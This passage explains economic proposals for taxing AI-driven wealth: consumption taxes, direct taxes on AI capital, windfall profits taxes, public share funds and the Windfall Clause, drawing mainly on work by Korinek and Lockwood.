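One proposal is for governments to rely mainly on taxing consumption as AI reduces the share of income that goes to wages. A constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, someone who spends $100 gets goods that cost $80 before tax, the same effect as a 20% tax on the wages or savings that paid for them. An AI shareholder would therefore pay some tax on an existing fortune when spending it, without the government taking any shares.

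That works less well if the owners of AI companies become so rich that they spend only a tiny part of their income. The paper also considers a later stage in which AI systems produce most of the world's output and reinvest it, so humans consume little of it. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. A higher rate would let people consume more at first but would slow the growth of the taxed capital.

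Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing economic rents at every stage. They suggest that governments could supplement the basic tax on AI capital with windfall profits taxes that apply when returns exceed set thresholds. But they acknowledge that a high return may only be compensation for risk.

Korinek and Lockwood are more sceptical about surprise taxes on existing capital. In theory these do less damage than a continuing tax on the normal return, but they consider them impractical because investors would see them as expropriation and fear that the government might impose another. Their paper doesn't discuss the Sanders bill, but the objection applies to the bill's demand for half the shares of existing companies. One alternative they describe is for governments to buy shares with tax revenue. That would be slow, since half of the imaginary company would cost $2tn at its market price.

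A shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, presents windfall clauses and public funds as complements to tax reform. It describes windfall clauses as a form of insurance "without requiring new taxes". If AI disappoints, the public receives little but also needs little help, and if AI transforms the economy, the payments rise just as revenue from taxes on wages falls. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The article states that Anthropic had no input.)

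A public fund would insure a government against lost wage taxes better than the Windfall Clause would. If a government owns shares in AI companies, the shares should rise in value when it loses tax revenue from wages, provided it has bought the right ones. Under the Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it, the money would go to a distributor working for the whole world, so a government that lost revenue might get very little of it. The insurance would also fail if the company broke its promise, and the company would have the most to gain from doing so in the same year that the public needed the money.
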